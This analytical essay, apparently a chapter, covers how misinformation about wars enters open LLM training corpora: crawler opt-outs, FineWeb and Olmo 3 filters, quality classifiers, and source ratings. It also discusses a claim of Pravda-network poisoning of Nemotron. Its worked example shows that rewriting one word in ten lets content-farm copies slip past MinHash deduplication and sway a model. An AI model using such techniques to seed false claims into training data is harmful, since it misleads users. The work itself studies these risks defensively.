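*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* goes beyond the preferences site owners state in robots.txt files and examines text that ended up in a corpus. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, comes from FineWeb, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl. The researchers used State Media Monitor, a database of state and public broadcasters, to divide outlets into those whose governments control the editorial line, such as RT, and independent ones, such as the BBC.

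Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because pages from independent state media largely disappeared from the crawls. Based on the size of each crawl, independent pages fell from roughly 470,000 to 20,000, while controlled pages rose from roughly 300,000 to 350,000. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, and state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19%.

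The change between those two dates was uneven. Controlled pages more than doubled in 2016 and outnumbered independent pages for the first time. Their share rose sharply again in 2024, when independent pages fell several-fold and controlled pages changed far less. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* attributes the 2024 shift to publishers opting out of crawlers. The timing fits, although the paper does not match each lost page to a change in robots.txt.

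State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled in 2025. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. This affects about nine million pages, more than a tenth of the English dataset. The relabeling raises the controlled share in early years as well as late ones, so it cannot by itself produce the upward trend. When the researchers repeated the calculation with labels from 2022, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%, a slightly smaller increase than with the 2025 labels.

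The "controlled" group includes Al Jazeera as well as RT, and some of its outlets do a good deal of ordinary reporting, so the label doesn't mean that what they publish is false. The dataset leaves out private newspapers and content farms, so it can't show whether farms have filled the space that independent broadcasters left.

### Do the opt-outs make training data worse?

If reputable sites opt out of web crawls and unreliable ones don't, the unreliable share of a corpus should rise. Suppose that of 100 pages about a battle, 80 are reliable and 20 are not. If half of the reliable pages disappear, the unreliable share rises from 20% to 33%, even though no unreliable pages were added. Whether this happens in real training data depends on how much reliable text the opt-outs actually remove.

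A fair amount of reputable news opts out of web crawls. *terms.txt* (2026) summarises an audit of widely used corpora in which the share of tokens restricted by robots.txt rose from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than 5% a year later. Among the most actively maintained sites, the share was over a quarter.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) test the consequences of opting out most directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They took FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, and removed pages from sites that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the corpus by 8% and made news articles rarer and personal blogs more common. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on each version. The models averaged 42.5% on ten general benchmarks with the opted-out sites and 42.8% without them. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%.

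A newspaper's articles can remain in a corpus after it opts out of crawling. In the full corpus, 0.35% of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times page. In the reduced corpus, 0.27% still did, largely because other sites had republished the articles, so about three quarters of the overlap survived the newspaper's opt-out. Content farms that rewrite news reports may also carry accurate facts into a corpus this way, along with their own additions.

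The reduced model did worse on one kind of question, which presents facts altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such falsehoods. The models were small, though, and general benchmarks ask mostly about things that many websites describe, such as school science, so they give little idea of how well a model would answer questions about a strike on a Ukrainian port that three newspapers and thirty content farms covered.

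Opt-outs limit what a model could learn about recent wars much more than what it could learn about older ones. Common Crawl applies a site's robots.txt when it visits, and old crawls keep whatever they collected before the site opted out. If a newspaper barred CCBot in late 2023, the archive may still have its reports on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but not its reports on the 2026 strikes on Iran.

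Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a trade body for US digital publishers sent Common Crawl a legal letter in June 2026. The letter demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting members' protected content and remove what it already has. The BBC, Reuters, the Associated Press and hundreds of other news sites are already on Common Crawl's list of owners who have asked to opt out. The trade body doubts that Common Crawl follows these requests fully. If Common Crawl did, its archive would lose coverage of older wars too.

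Licensing deals can give AI companies access to news sites that block other bots. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, has barred all bots by default since May 2026, but its exceptions include three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with the newspaper's parent company. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, also found that The Atlantic admits bots associated with its licensing deals. By the measure in the robots.txt study, a site like the Journal's counts as barring AI crawlers, even though OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, can read it.

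A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on licences may lose little when newspapers close their sites, while a university that builds an open model from Common Crawl loses the articles entirely. Companies rarely disclose how much licensed text they use in training, so it is hard to judge how much that text improves a model. Default bans are still rare. Deck cites an analysis of 1,000 English-language publishers in which about 2% barred every bot they had not exempted.

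AI developers clearly also collect a great deal of text themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that crawlers gathering training data made up 67.5% of AI-driven web traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists separate crawlers for Meta and Amazon, among others. A site can also block the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, which keeps its text out of Gemini's training without removing it from Google's search results. A publisher has to know each of these names to block them all. A page missing from Common Crawl may well be in a private collection, and a private crawler that ran JavaScript could read the Glassbridge pages that CCBot stored empty.

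Some crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit, which sells licensing services to publishers, found that 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, and its figure doesn't separate training from other uses. But to the extent that crawlers ignore the rules, reputable articles stay in training data, which reduces any imbalance between them and content-farm pages. Better compliance would widen it. In October 2026, large AI companies promised to honour a single standard blocking instruction, according to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026). If they keep the promise, more publishers will probably opt out, since they will no longer have to name every bot.

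On this evidence, opt-outs probably worsen the mix of text about recent events in open corpora and in models whose developers depend on those corpora. The effect could be small for the richest companies.

### When a model looks the page up instead

A publisher can block an AI company's training crawler and still allow the one that finds pages for the company's chatbot. OpenAI, for instance, uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages when a user's question requires them. Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to pages fetched for a user. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not, since a person asked for the page, and that Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all its bots respect it. A chatbot may therefore be able to read new articles from a newspaper that was never in its training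 data.

If the reliable pages are closed to retrieval as well, the model has to use what is left. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested a similar situation by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries involved. The models answered without any articles, with Wikipedia articles, or with state-media articles. In some runs the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, and in others they came from all the claimants.

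To measure bias, the researchers compared answers in the language of the country that controls the territory with answers in the other claimants' languages:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{controller}} - A_{\text{others}}}{A_{\text{others}}}$$

Each *A* is the share of answers that agree with Wikipedia about who controls the territory. If the share is 80% in the controlling country's language and 40% in the others, Δ is 100%.

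With English-language articles from only one country's state media, Δ went above 100% for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. English articles, which governments aim at foreigners, made the answers diverge more than articles in the country's own language did. The experiment can't show whether this is because the English articles are more slanted or because the models follow English text more readily. Articles from every claimant made every model's answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate, and agreement with Wikipedia was lowest in this condition.

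State-media articles lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of sixteen settings and raised it in two, whereas Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight. The Wikipedia result is less impressive than it looks because Wikipedia also supplied the answers counted as correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and who owns a territory is often disputed in a way that the destruction of a port is not. The researchers also chose what the models could read, but a real search engine might have ranked a better source or a content farm first.

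## What corpus filters remove, and what record of the source is kept

Developers discard most of a web crawl before they train a model on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and trained its Olmo 3 models on about 3.15 billion, or one in eighty. The filters select pages by language, layout and style, and by whether they copy other pages. They don't check whether the events described happened, so a fluent article about an invented strike probably has a better chance of being kept than the average page.

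### One article's way through the filters

Suppose a content farm turns the false story about the Mykolaiv port into a 400-word English article, with a headline, eighteen short paragraphs and a line inviting readers to subscribe. FineWeb's filters are good ones to test it against, because Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published their thresholds and code in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Newer corpora are built in much the same way. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which covers European Portuguese, describes the usual method as filtering and deduplicating Common Crawl.

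A program called trafilatura first extracts the main text from the page's HTML and drops most menus and other text that repeats across a site. This step keeps the article but may remove a footer notice that AI wrote it.

FineWeb then removes pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult sites. The Olmo 3 blocklist also covers spam, but it would stop the article only if somebody had already listed the farm as a spammer. Blocklists are one of the few steps where a site's identity matters. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) points out that the quality signals in these pipelines come from the text alone.

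Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that the text is English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. About 40% of crawled pages meet that threshold, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a companion corpus built from the other 60%. Our article passes easily. A Russian or Ukrainian version would go into the FineWeb2 pipeline instead.

FineWeb also applies rules about a page's form. Some come from older corpora and drop pages that are very short, repeat themselves or contain placeholder text. Penedo and colleagues added three more, which drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines hold at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The Mykolaiv article passes all three, since 18 of its 20 lines end in a full stop, no line repeats, and at most two are short.

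The filters would be more likely to remove the web page of the original video. If the page consists of a title, some hashtags and the titles of thirty other videos, FineWeb drops it because hardly any of its lines end in punctuation. The rules therefore remove some content-farm material, but they tend to keep material written in paragraphs.

Penedo and colleagues chose these rules by experiment. They compared more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, which gave them sixteen candidate rules, and then trained small models to see which rules raised benchmark scores most. The three rules they kept remove about 22% of the tokens and raise the average score by about 1%. The benchmarks test common sense and academic knowledge, so a rule that removed false war reports would probably not have changed the scores, and they would have rejected it.

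### Why a reworded copy survives

Deduplication matters for content farms because they reuse so much of their material. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which compares pages by their 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of 5-grams in two pages, the Jaccard similarity of the pages is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of 5-grams (sequences of five consecutive words) that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, "the attack left the port in ruins" contains three 5-grams. Changing "port" to "harbour" alters all three, so the two sentences have a similarity of zero even though they share six of their seven words.

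Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long, so MinHash gives each page a short signature. A hash function turns every 5-gram into a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability *J*. FineWeb does this with 112 hash functions and sorts the results into 14 buckets of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket, which happens with probability

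$$P = 1 - \left(1 - J^{8}\right)^{14}$$

The 400-word article has 396 5-grams if none repeats. Suppose another farm copies it and replaces *k* words, spaced at least five words apart and away from the ends. Each replacement changes five 5-grams, so the two versions share 396 − 5*k* of the 396 + 5*k* distinct 5-grams that appear in either.

| Words replaced, out of 400 | Jaccard similarity | Chance that MinHash matches the copies |
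|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

MinHash almost always catches a copy that differs only in its headline, but if one word in ten is changed, it misses the copy about 499 times in 500. A chatbot rewriting an article would normally change much more than that, so thirty rewrites of one article about an invented strike would count as thirty separate articles. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, reports the same MinHash settings, so the numbers in the table apply to newer corpora too.

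FineWeb also leaves many exact copies in place, because it removes duplicates only within each of its 96 crawls. Removing duplicates across all crawls would shrink the 118 million state-media articles in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* to 58 million. Penedo and colleagues decided against this for FineWeb because, when they tried it, they lost up to 90% of the oldest crawls. In one 2013 crawl they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

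The Olmo 3 pipeline is stricter. It removes exact copies across the whole corpus, then near-copies, then long passages that recur in different documents. These steps cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The near-copy step also relies on Jaccard similarity, so a thorough rewrite should pass it. The developers later put some repetition back by training more than once on documents with high quality scores.

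### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page. Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and calls this only a proxy for how well the trained model will do on benchmarks. Whether a page is true affects its score only if truth influenced the examples used to train the classifier.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a classifier on most of these ratings, applied it to FineWeb and kept pages scoring at least 3. This filtering cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and, in a test with small models, raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%. A sensational report of a strike would probably fail the filter. An explainer on why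 the port matters to grain exports that mentions the invented strike in its second paragraph would have a better chance of passing, since the classifier favours pages about history, culture and politics.

The Olmo 3 classifier learned from different examples, following the recipe of an earlier open corpus called DCLM. Its positive examples include explanations from a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple language, and several collections of chatbot conversations. Its negative examples are ordinary web pages. Content farms often use chatbots to write articles, so their prose may resemble the positive examples more than a hurried local newspaper report does. This is an inference from the training examples, and confirming it would require scoring real content-farm articles.

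Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested how a filter treats sites of known reliability. They rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter, which learned to tell Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085). With this many articles, a large difference would have shown up.

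This is surprising because the filter's positive examples included many articles from the BBC, The Guardian and The New York Times. The filter seems to have learned what such articles look like, which unreliable outlets can copy. Gururangan and colleagues also scored opinion pieces from American school newspapers. Pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Doubling a piece's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. A long, impersonal article about a war has much the same features as the pieces that scored high.

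The GPT-3 filter dates from 2020, and newer classifiers are trained on different examples, so they may separate reliable from unreliable outlets better or worse than it does. Some of their scores have little to do with a page's content. Ostendorff found that the DCLM classifier, trained on English text, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. Across ten classifiers, roughly half of the variation in scores was between sites and the rest between pages on the same site, so a classifier may keep some of a farm's articles and remove others.

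Some state media articles clearly pass the filters, as those in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* show. The dataset contains only pages that passed, so it can't show whether the filters removed a larger or smaller share of state media articles than of other pages.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on an unfiltered pool from Common Crawl with models trained on filtered versions of it. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on the unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss, given enough training. If this holds for much larger models, developers with plenty of computing power have a reason to filter less, which would let more content-farm pages into the training data. But loss doesn't measure truth, so the result isn't evidence that unfiltered text makes a model's statements about wars more accurate.

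### Brandizzi's count of Pravda pages

Brandizzi reports in *The Digital Poisoners* that the pro-Russian Pravda network has got into a carefully filtered corpus. The count would be alarming if it were right. Brandizzi searched for pages from 306 domains in Nemotron, an NVIDIA corpus that sorts web pages by quality. The low-quality part contained 6,920 such pages, or 2 per million, and the high-quality part contained 21,998, or 30 per million. On these figures, the quality classifier left the propaganda fifteen times as concentrated in the high-quality part as in the low-quality part.

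However, the method has serious problems, because the post does not include the final list of domains, which may include ordinary newspapers. Brandizzi first searched for addresses containing "pravda", the Russian word for truth and a common newspaper name, and then assembled the 306 domains from published lists. In Brandizzi's larger count in Common Crawl, 34% of the pages were in Ukrainian and 34% in Slovak. Ukrainska Pravda is one of Ukraine's best-known independent news sites, and Slovakia has a daily newspaper called Pravda. If the list included them, they could account for most of the pages.

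The dates support the same conclusion. Brandizzi counted 3,783 pages from 2013 and 879,992 from 2020, but DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) dates the network's Pravda-named sites to 2022 and the earliest articles on its predecessors to March 2014. It also reports that the network has no links to the Russian media outlets called Pravda, and that 21 sites the network set up for Ukrainian cities in 2024 publish in Russian. The use of Russian on those sites makes a large Ukrainian-language share even harder to explain.

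Brandizzi seems to mean Nemotron-CC, an English corpus made from Common Crawl. A count of nearly 29,000 pages is hard to reconcile with the 37 English-language articles that DFRLab found there in November 2024.

Brandizzi's own analysis also suggests a much smaller problem. It classified about 2.68% of the pages in Common Crawl as hardcore propaganda. If the same share applied to Nemotron, only about 775 of the 28,918 pages would qualify. Even that figure is a guess, because Brandizzi did not analyse English pages. The 28,918 pages are probably mostly ordinary journalism from sites with a similar name. At most, the count suggests that news writing tends to score well regardless of who publishes it.

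### Removing or down-weighting unreliable sites

A developer could use ratings of news sites to remove unreliable ones, or could keep their pages but train on them less often. Suppose three newspapers and thirty content farms publish one article each about a strike. If a farm's article counts *w* times as much as a newspaper's, the newspapers' share of the coverage is

$$\frac{3}{3 + 30w}$$

If three reports and thirty rewritten farm articles that deduplication missed are weighted equally, the reports make up 9% of the total weight. Cutting the farms' weight to a tenth would raise that share to 50%, so the rewritten articles would no longer outweigh the reports. Dropping the farms would raise it to 100%.

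This calculation describes only the corpus, and the effect on a model's answers is unknown. Work on credibility scores has mostly measured how well they match human ratings, without training a language model on the filtered text. The closest test is the reverse experiment by Fan and colleagues, who removed more than a thousand news publishers from the training data and found almost no change on general benchmarks.

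The ratings cover only a small part of the web. NewsGuard has rated over 10,000 domains and treats a score below 60 as untrustworthy, according to *The Role of Search Engines* (2025). *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an open alternative, lists 2,672 domains. An analysis by Ostendorff, by contrast, included 5.65 million hosts from a single crawl. Most of those hosts don't publish news and need no rating, but the gap is still a problem because content farms are easy to replace. At the rate NewsGuard was finding new ones, a year-old list would have missed thousands.

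A language model could rate the unlisted sites, but it may know nothing about them. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples of a Llama model guessing from a site's name. The model assumed that migrationcenter.co.uk, which human raters consider unreliable, had some expertise in British immigration. *CrediBench* (2025) asked language models to score sites and found an average error of about 15% of the scale, with the largest over 70%. Models without web search declined to rate between 20% and 40% of the sites.

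### Scores from links

A program can also use links between sites to rate a site that nobody has reviewed. If reliable sites mostly link to other reliable sites, the program can start from known examples and estimate the rest. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which links helped researchers detect web spam better than page text alone did.

Links have been a poor guide to which pages make good training data. DCLM sorted pages into five groups by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked sites link to a site, and no group trained a better model than a random sample did. Ostendorff describes another experiment, in which a simulated crawler that chose the most-linked pages got 69.5% of the best achievable performance, compared with 78.1% for a crawler that chose at random. These tests measured general usefulness rather than honesty, so links could still help to predict honesty.

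*CrediBench* tests that idea by combining text with a map of links between sites. In one of its tests, a model trained on all types of site classified 77.4% of them correctly. This is well above chance, but a filter this accurate could still remove many reliable sites. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sites are unreliable and the model is 77.4% accurate on both kinds. It would catch about 39 unreliable sites and wrongly flag about 215 reliable ones. A developer who removed every flagged site would lose more than five reliable sites for each unreliable one. Giving flagged sites less weight would do less damage than removing them.

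Links can also mislead because people link to pages they are criticising. *Link by link*, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found links to the Pravda network on the websites of The Washington Post, George Mason University and NewsGuard. A program that treated every link as a recommendation would raise the network's score even when the link came from a fact-checker exposing it.

### Are the ratings fair?

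One objection to using credibility ratings is that raters have their own views. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, calls them contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A developer who adopted one company's list would give that company considerable influence over what models learn. Combining several lists reduces the dependence on any one. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a combined score for 11,520 news domains, drawn from six databases. Combining lists helps with individual mistakes and quirks, but less with biases that the raters share, such as paying most attention to English-language sites.

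Removing sites could also take away a lot of the text available in small languages. State-controlled outlets supply about 10% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 7% of the Serbian pages in Latin script and 5% of the Belarusian ones. Much of this text is about sport, weather or local affairs, and a model can learn the language from it whatever the government's line on politics. A developer could instead reduce the weight of these outlets only for pages about politics and war. The Olmo 3 pipeline already sorts pages into 24 topics, including politics, and into 20 levels of quality within each, so also sorting the politics pages by credibility should be feasible. That might leave very little text about politics in Uyghur, and a model trained on little text about a subject may also get it wrong.

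I think the most serious objection to rating whole sites is that poor sites also publish true reports. Most content farms take at least some of their material from real news, so filtering by site removes accurate summaries of peace talks along with invented strikes. Content farms rarely have their own reporters, so less is lost if the original report is also in the corpus. But many newspapers now block crawlers, so the farm's version may be the only one available. Ratings can also be too generous, and a filter based on reputation might well have kept the false Indian television reports that Islamabad had fallen.

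The order of the filters affects how much reliable reporting is lost. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen page from each group of near-copies. If a group contains a newspaper's report and a content farm's copy of it, FineWeb may keep the farm's page. A developer who then removed unreliable sites would lose the report. Removing those sites before deduplication avoids this, but requires rating many more pages.

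Giving less weight to political and war news from poorly rated sites looks worth trying. It would require only a modest change to existing pipelines and do little harm where the ratings are wrong. It would miss new farms, so it can't replace better ways of finding rewritten copies.

### What the corpus records and the model never gets

FineWeb stores each page's text with its web address, the date of the crawl, the crawl and archive file it came from, its language and its length. It has no separate field for the publisher, the author or the date of publication. If a crawler fetches a 2022 article again in 2024, the corpus records the 2024 date for that copy. Anyone who wants the original date has to look for it in the text or on the website, where the page may have changed.

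In ordinary pretraining, the model receives only an article's text. The web address stays in the database unless the developer adds a source label. If a content farm's article opens with "Reuters reports", the model trains on those words with no indication that they came from a content farm. Likewise, if text extraction removes the byline and agency name from a real Reuters report, the model gets no indication that the report came from Reuters.

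Deduplication also makes the record of the source less reliable. When only one page from a group of near-copies is kept, the address in the corpus may belong to a copier. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the most recently crawled version from each group. This could help if a newspaper has made a small correction to an article, since the corrected page may replace the old one. It could also replace the newspaper's page with a later copy from a content farm. An investigator who counts a domain's pages in the finished corpus is therefore counting only the pages that survived deduplication. That count can differ a lot from the number the domain published, and the domain may not have written those pages first.

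### Tracing an answer back to a page

If the corpus is public, people can search it for the source of a model's answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long stretches of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. A user who got a false answer about a port could see within seconds whether the wording matched a training page. For models with unpublished corpora, outsiders have to use indirect methods such as DFRLab's completion test on Llama.

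A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that this page caused the answer. "The port was completely destroyed" could appear in articles about dozens of ports, and a model might produce the phrase without having learned it from any particular one. Even a page that tells the same story may be one of thirty that do, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

Finding no match proves even less. In the article with one word in ten replaced, no unchanged stretch is longer than nine words. A model that learned a claim from several rewritten versions could state it in words that appear in none of them. Exact matching therefore works best for quotations and press releases and worst for the rewritten stories that content farms produce.

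Influence functions are meant to measure causes more directly. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if a training document had been given slightly more or less weight. To test them, *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained on a full corpus with models trained after the researchers removed the text that supported certain facts. The removal had surprisingly little effect. A model trained on Wikipedia gave the right answer for 13.4% of 7,731 facts, or about a thousand, but it had learned only 261 facts that the model trained on the reduced text had not.

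Some of the other right answers were probably lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test, and the researchers may have missed some supporting text. The models had also learned few facts to begin with, so larger ones could behave differently. Still, the result suggests that deleting the obvious pages containing a false claim from a corpus may not remove the claim from the model.

### What developers have to disclose

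The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company must name the main public datasets it used, describe its crawlers and when they collected data, and list the top 10% of domains by volume of content scraped. Small companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025.

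Most websites contain little text, so a content farm that posts dozens of articles a day could easily reach the top 10% by amount of text. Researchers could then compare the published domains with NewsGuard's list, which would give them the first broad evidence about which large developers collect text from content farms. The template doesn't require a company to list individual pages or to say how much weight it gave each domain in training. The domain list also covers only text collected by the developer's own crawlers, not text it bought or took from a public corpus. Researchers can search the stored addresses in a public corpus such as FineWeb, but for licensed or private collections they have to rely on the developer's general description.

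## How repetition in training text becomes a belief

A content-farm article that gets through the filters is one page among billions and seldom changes a model's answers on its own. How often a claim recurs affects whether a model learns it, and the number of pages that contradict it affects which version the model gives. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for commercial war commentary, so the evidence comes from studies of invented governments, disputed dates, trivia and Chinese state media.

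### How a fact gets into the weights

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learn facts one training step at a time. A step is one update to the model's weights, made after the model processes a batch of text. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, and resumed pretraining on its usual data. Every 100 steps, they inserted passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the models couldn't already know about them. Some passages appeared ten times verbatim, some ten times in different words, and some only once.

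The researchers then measured the probability the model gave to the missing words in test sentences. Some sentences were copied from a passage, others reworded it, and others required the model to combine several of the passage's statements.

The probability jumped just after each exposure and sank again while the model trained on other text. If the next exposure came soon enough, it added to what was left. Chang and colleagues found that the loss roughly follows

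$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Here *R*(*t*) is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after it peaked, and *a* measures how fast the model forgets. The model forgets quickly at first and then more slowly, losing as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 500 and 1,000.

Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than reworded ones, but those gains faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the experiment. Models trained on identical copies did much better on the exact sentence than on a paraphrase of it, a difference that almost disappeared with reworded passages. The rewriting that gets content-farm articles past deduplication therefore also helps a model learn the claim itself and not just one way of phrasing it.

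Rewording did less to make a claim last. On paraphrased test sentences, *a* was 0.24 for identical copies and 0.20 for reworded copies in the least trained model, 0.25 and 0.23 in the next model, and 0.21 for both in the most trained model.

If too much time passes between exposures to a fact, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They suggest it explains why models struggle with facts that few documents mention, which Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023. The threshold is a hypothesis based on the forgetting curves, and it probably differs between models. In the experiment, a model with seven billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with a billion, and current models are far larger than either.

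### 150 pages out of 200

In an invented example, a corpus of two billion pages includes 200 that mention a minor strike on a port. Fifty are based on reporting from the scene and say the port kept working. The other 150 are rewritten copies of one content-farm article that says the strike destroyed the port.

The 150 copies are about one page in 13 million, which sounds harmless. But almost none of the other pages have any bearing on how a sentence beginning "After the strike, the port was" should continue. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "destroyed" at that point, and suppose that "working" gets the rest. The 200 pages then add this much to the loss:

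$$-150 \log q - 50 \log(1-q)$$

The sum is lowest when *q* is 150/200, or 75%. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so the best value of *q* would still be 75% if the developer added another two billion pages about cooking and football.

Corpus size does affect whether the model learns about the strike at all. Developers usually shuffle a corpus, so one of the 150 copies of the false account would appear about every 13 million pages. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences. If each page filled one sequence, the false account would appear about every 6,500 steps and the accurate one about every 19,500, compared with every 100 steps in their experiment. A model might well learn neither, or it might learn only the false account, which would be worse than one would expect from the 75%.

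The calculation also assumes that the corpus contains no other relevant evidence. If it includes shipping records of grain leaving the port a week later, a good model may assign "destroyed" a lower probability than the 200 pages alone would imply.

Later corrections reduce the false share, but it takes a lot of them. If *c* new pages state only that the port kept working, the share falls to 150/(200 + *c*). But most corrections repeat the rumour to deny it. In the worst case, the model learns from the quoted rumour as if it were a plain statement, so each correction adds one false statement and one true one. The share is then (150 + *c*)/(200 + 2*c*), which never falls below half.

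| Corrections published | False share if they give only the true account | False share if they also repeat the rumour (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 50 | 60% | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 63% |
| 400 | 25% | 55% |

A real model partly accounts for words such as "falsely claimed", so its result should lie between the last two columns. Even so, few people would publish 50 corrections about a minor strike, let alone 400.

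The order of the training text also matters. In a shuffled corpus, a correction may come before the rumour it corrects, so being newer gives it no advantage. If the developer instead continues training a finished model on newer text, the corrections come last, and the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured weakens the earlier rumours more than the corrections. Text published after the knowledge cutoff has no effect on the model.

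### Do real models follow these shares?

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on rival accounts of obscure facts. The researchers collected 1,094 questions on which web pages disagree. For instance, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. They kept a question only if they found independent support for both answers, even when at most one could be right. They then asked 32 models these questions without giving them any documents to consult.

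The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for nearly all the rest. Averaged over all the models, 22.7% of answers about news and public information gave both accounts, compared with 38.7% of answers about people, organisations and events.

Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in an open web corpus supported each account. When support for the more common account was one standard deviation higher, the share of answers giving only one account was 14 percentage points higher. When support for the less common account was higher by the same amount, that share was 15 points lower, and the share giving both accounts was 15 points higher. This fits the port example, in which the 150 copies would make a model less likely to mention the account in the 50 reports.

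This is only an association, however, and the page counts come from an open corpus that may differ from the models' training data. The scores also measure only how many accounts an answer contains, not which one is missing. Pan and colleagues infer from the overall pattern that models usually omit the rarer account.

Their results show the effect of model size more clearly. The share of questions for which Qwen3.5 models gave no acceptable answer fell from 81% with two billion parameters to 8.5% with 397 billion. It was under 3% for the three strongest models in the study. The questions came from pages that a standard quality filter would have removed, so the best models do learn some very obscure things. They may easily learn about a strike from 200 pages, whatever the threshold was for a small model in 2024.

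The 75% figure assumes that models have no preference for the truth over the rumour, which may underestimate them. Krestnikov's small models slightly favoured correct answers over random errors, but mostly not over consistent ones. In a further experiment, he kept the same range of possible wrong answers but changed how he chose among them for the corpus. When the choice followed a pattern the models could learn, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%, though it was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the corpus. The models' slight preference for truth may therefore not help much against a rumour that 150 pages repeat with the same details.

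### Chinese state media in the training data

The most thorough study of real published text, by Waight and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. It consists of six smaller studies that progress from the training data to the answers of commercial models.

Researchers searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for Chinese documents that shared runs of five words with known state-coordinated articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached as high as 24%.

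The two shares in the port example also differ in real data. State media make up 1.64% of the whole corpus but 24% of the pages on subjects the state cares about.

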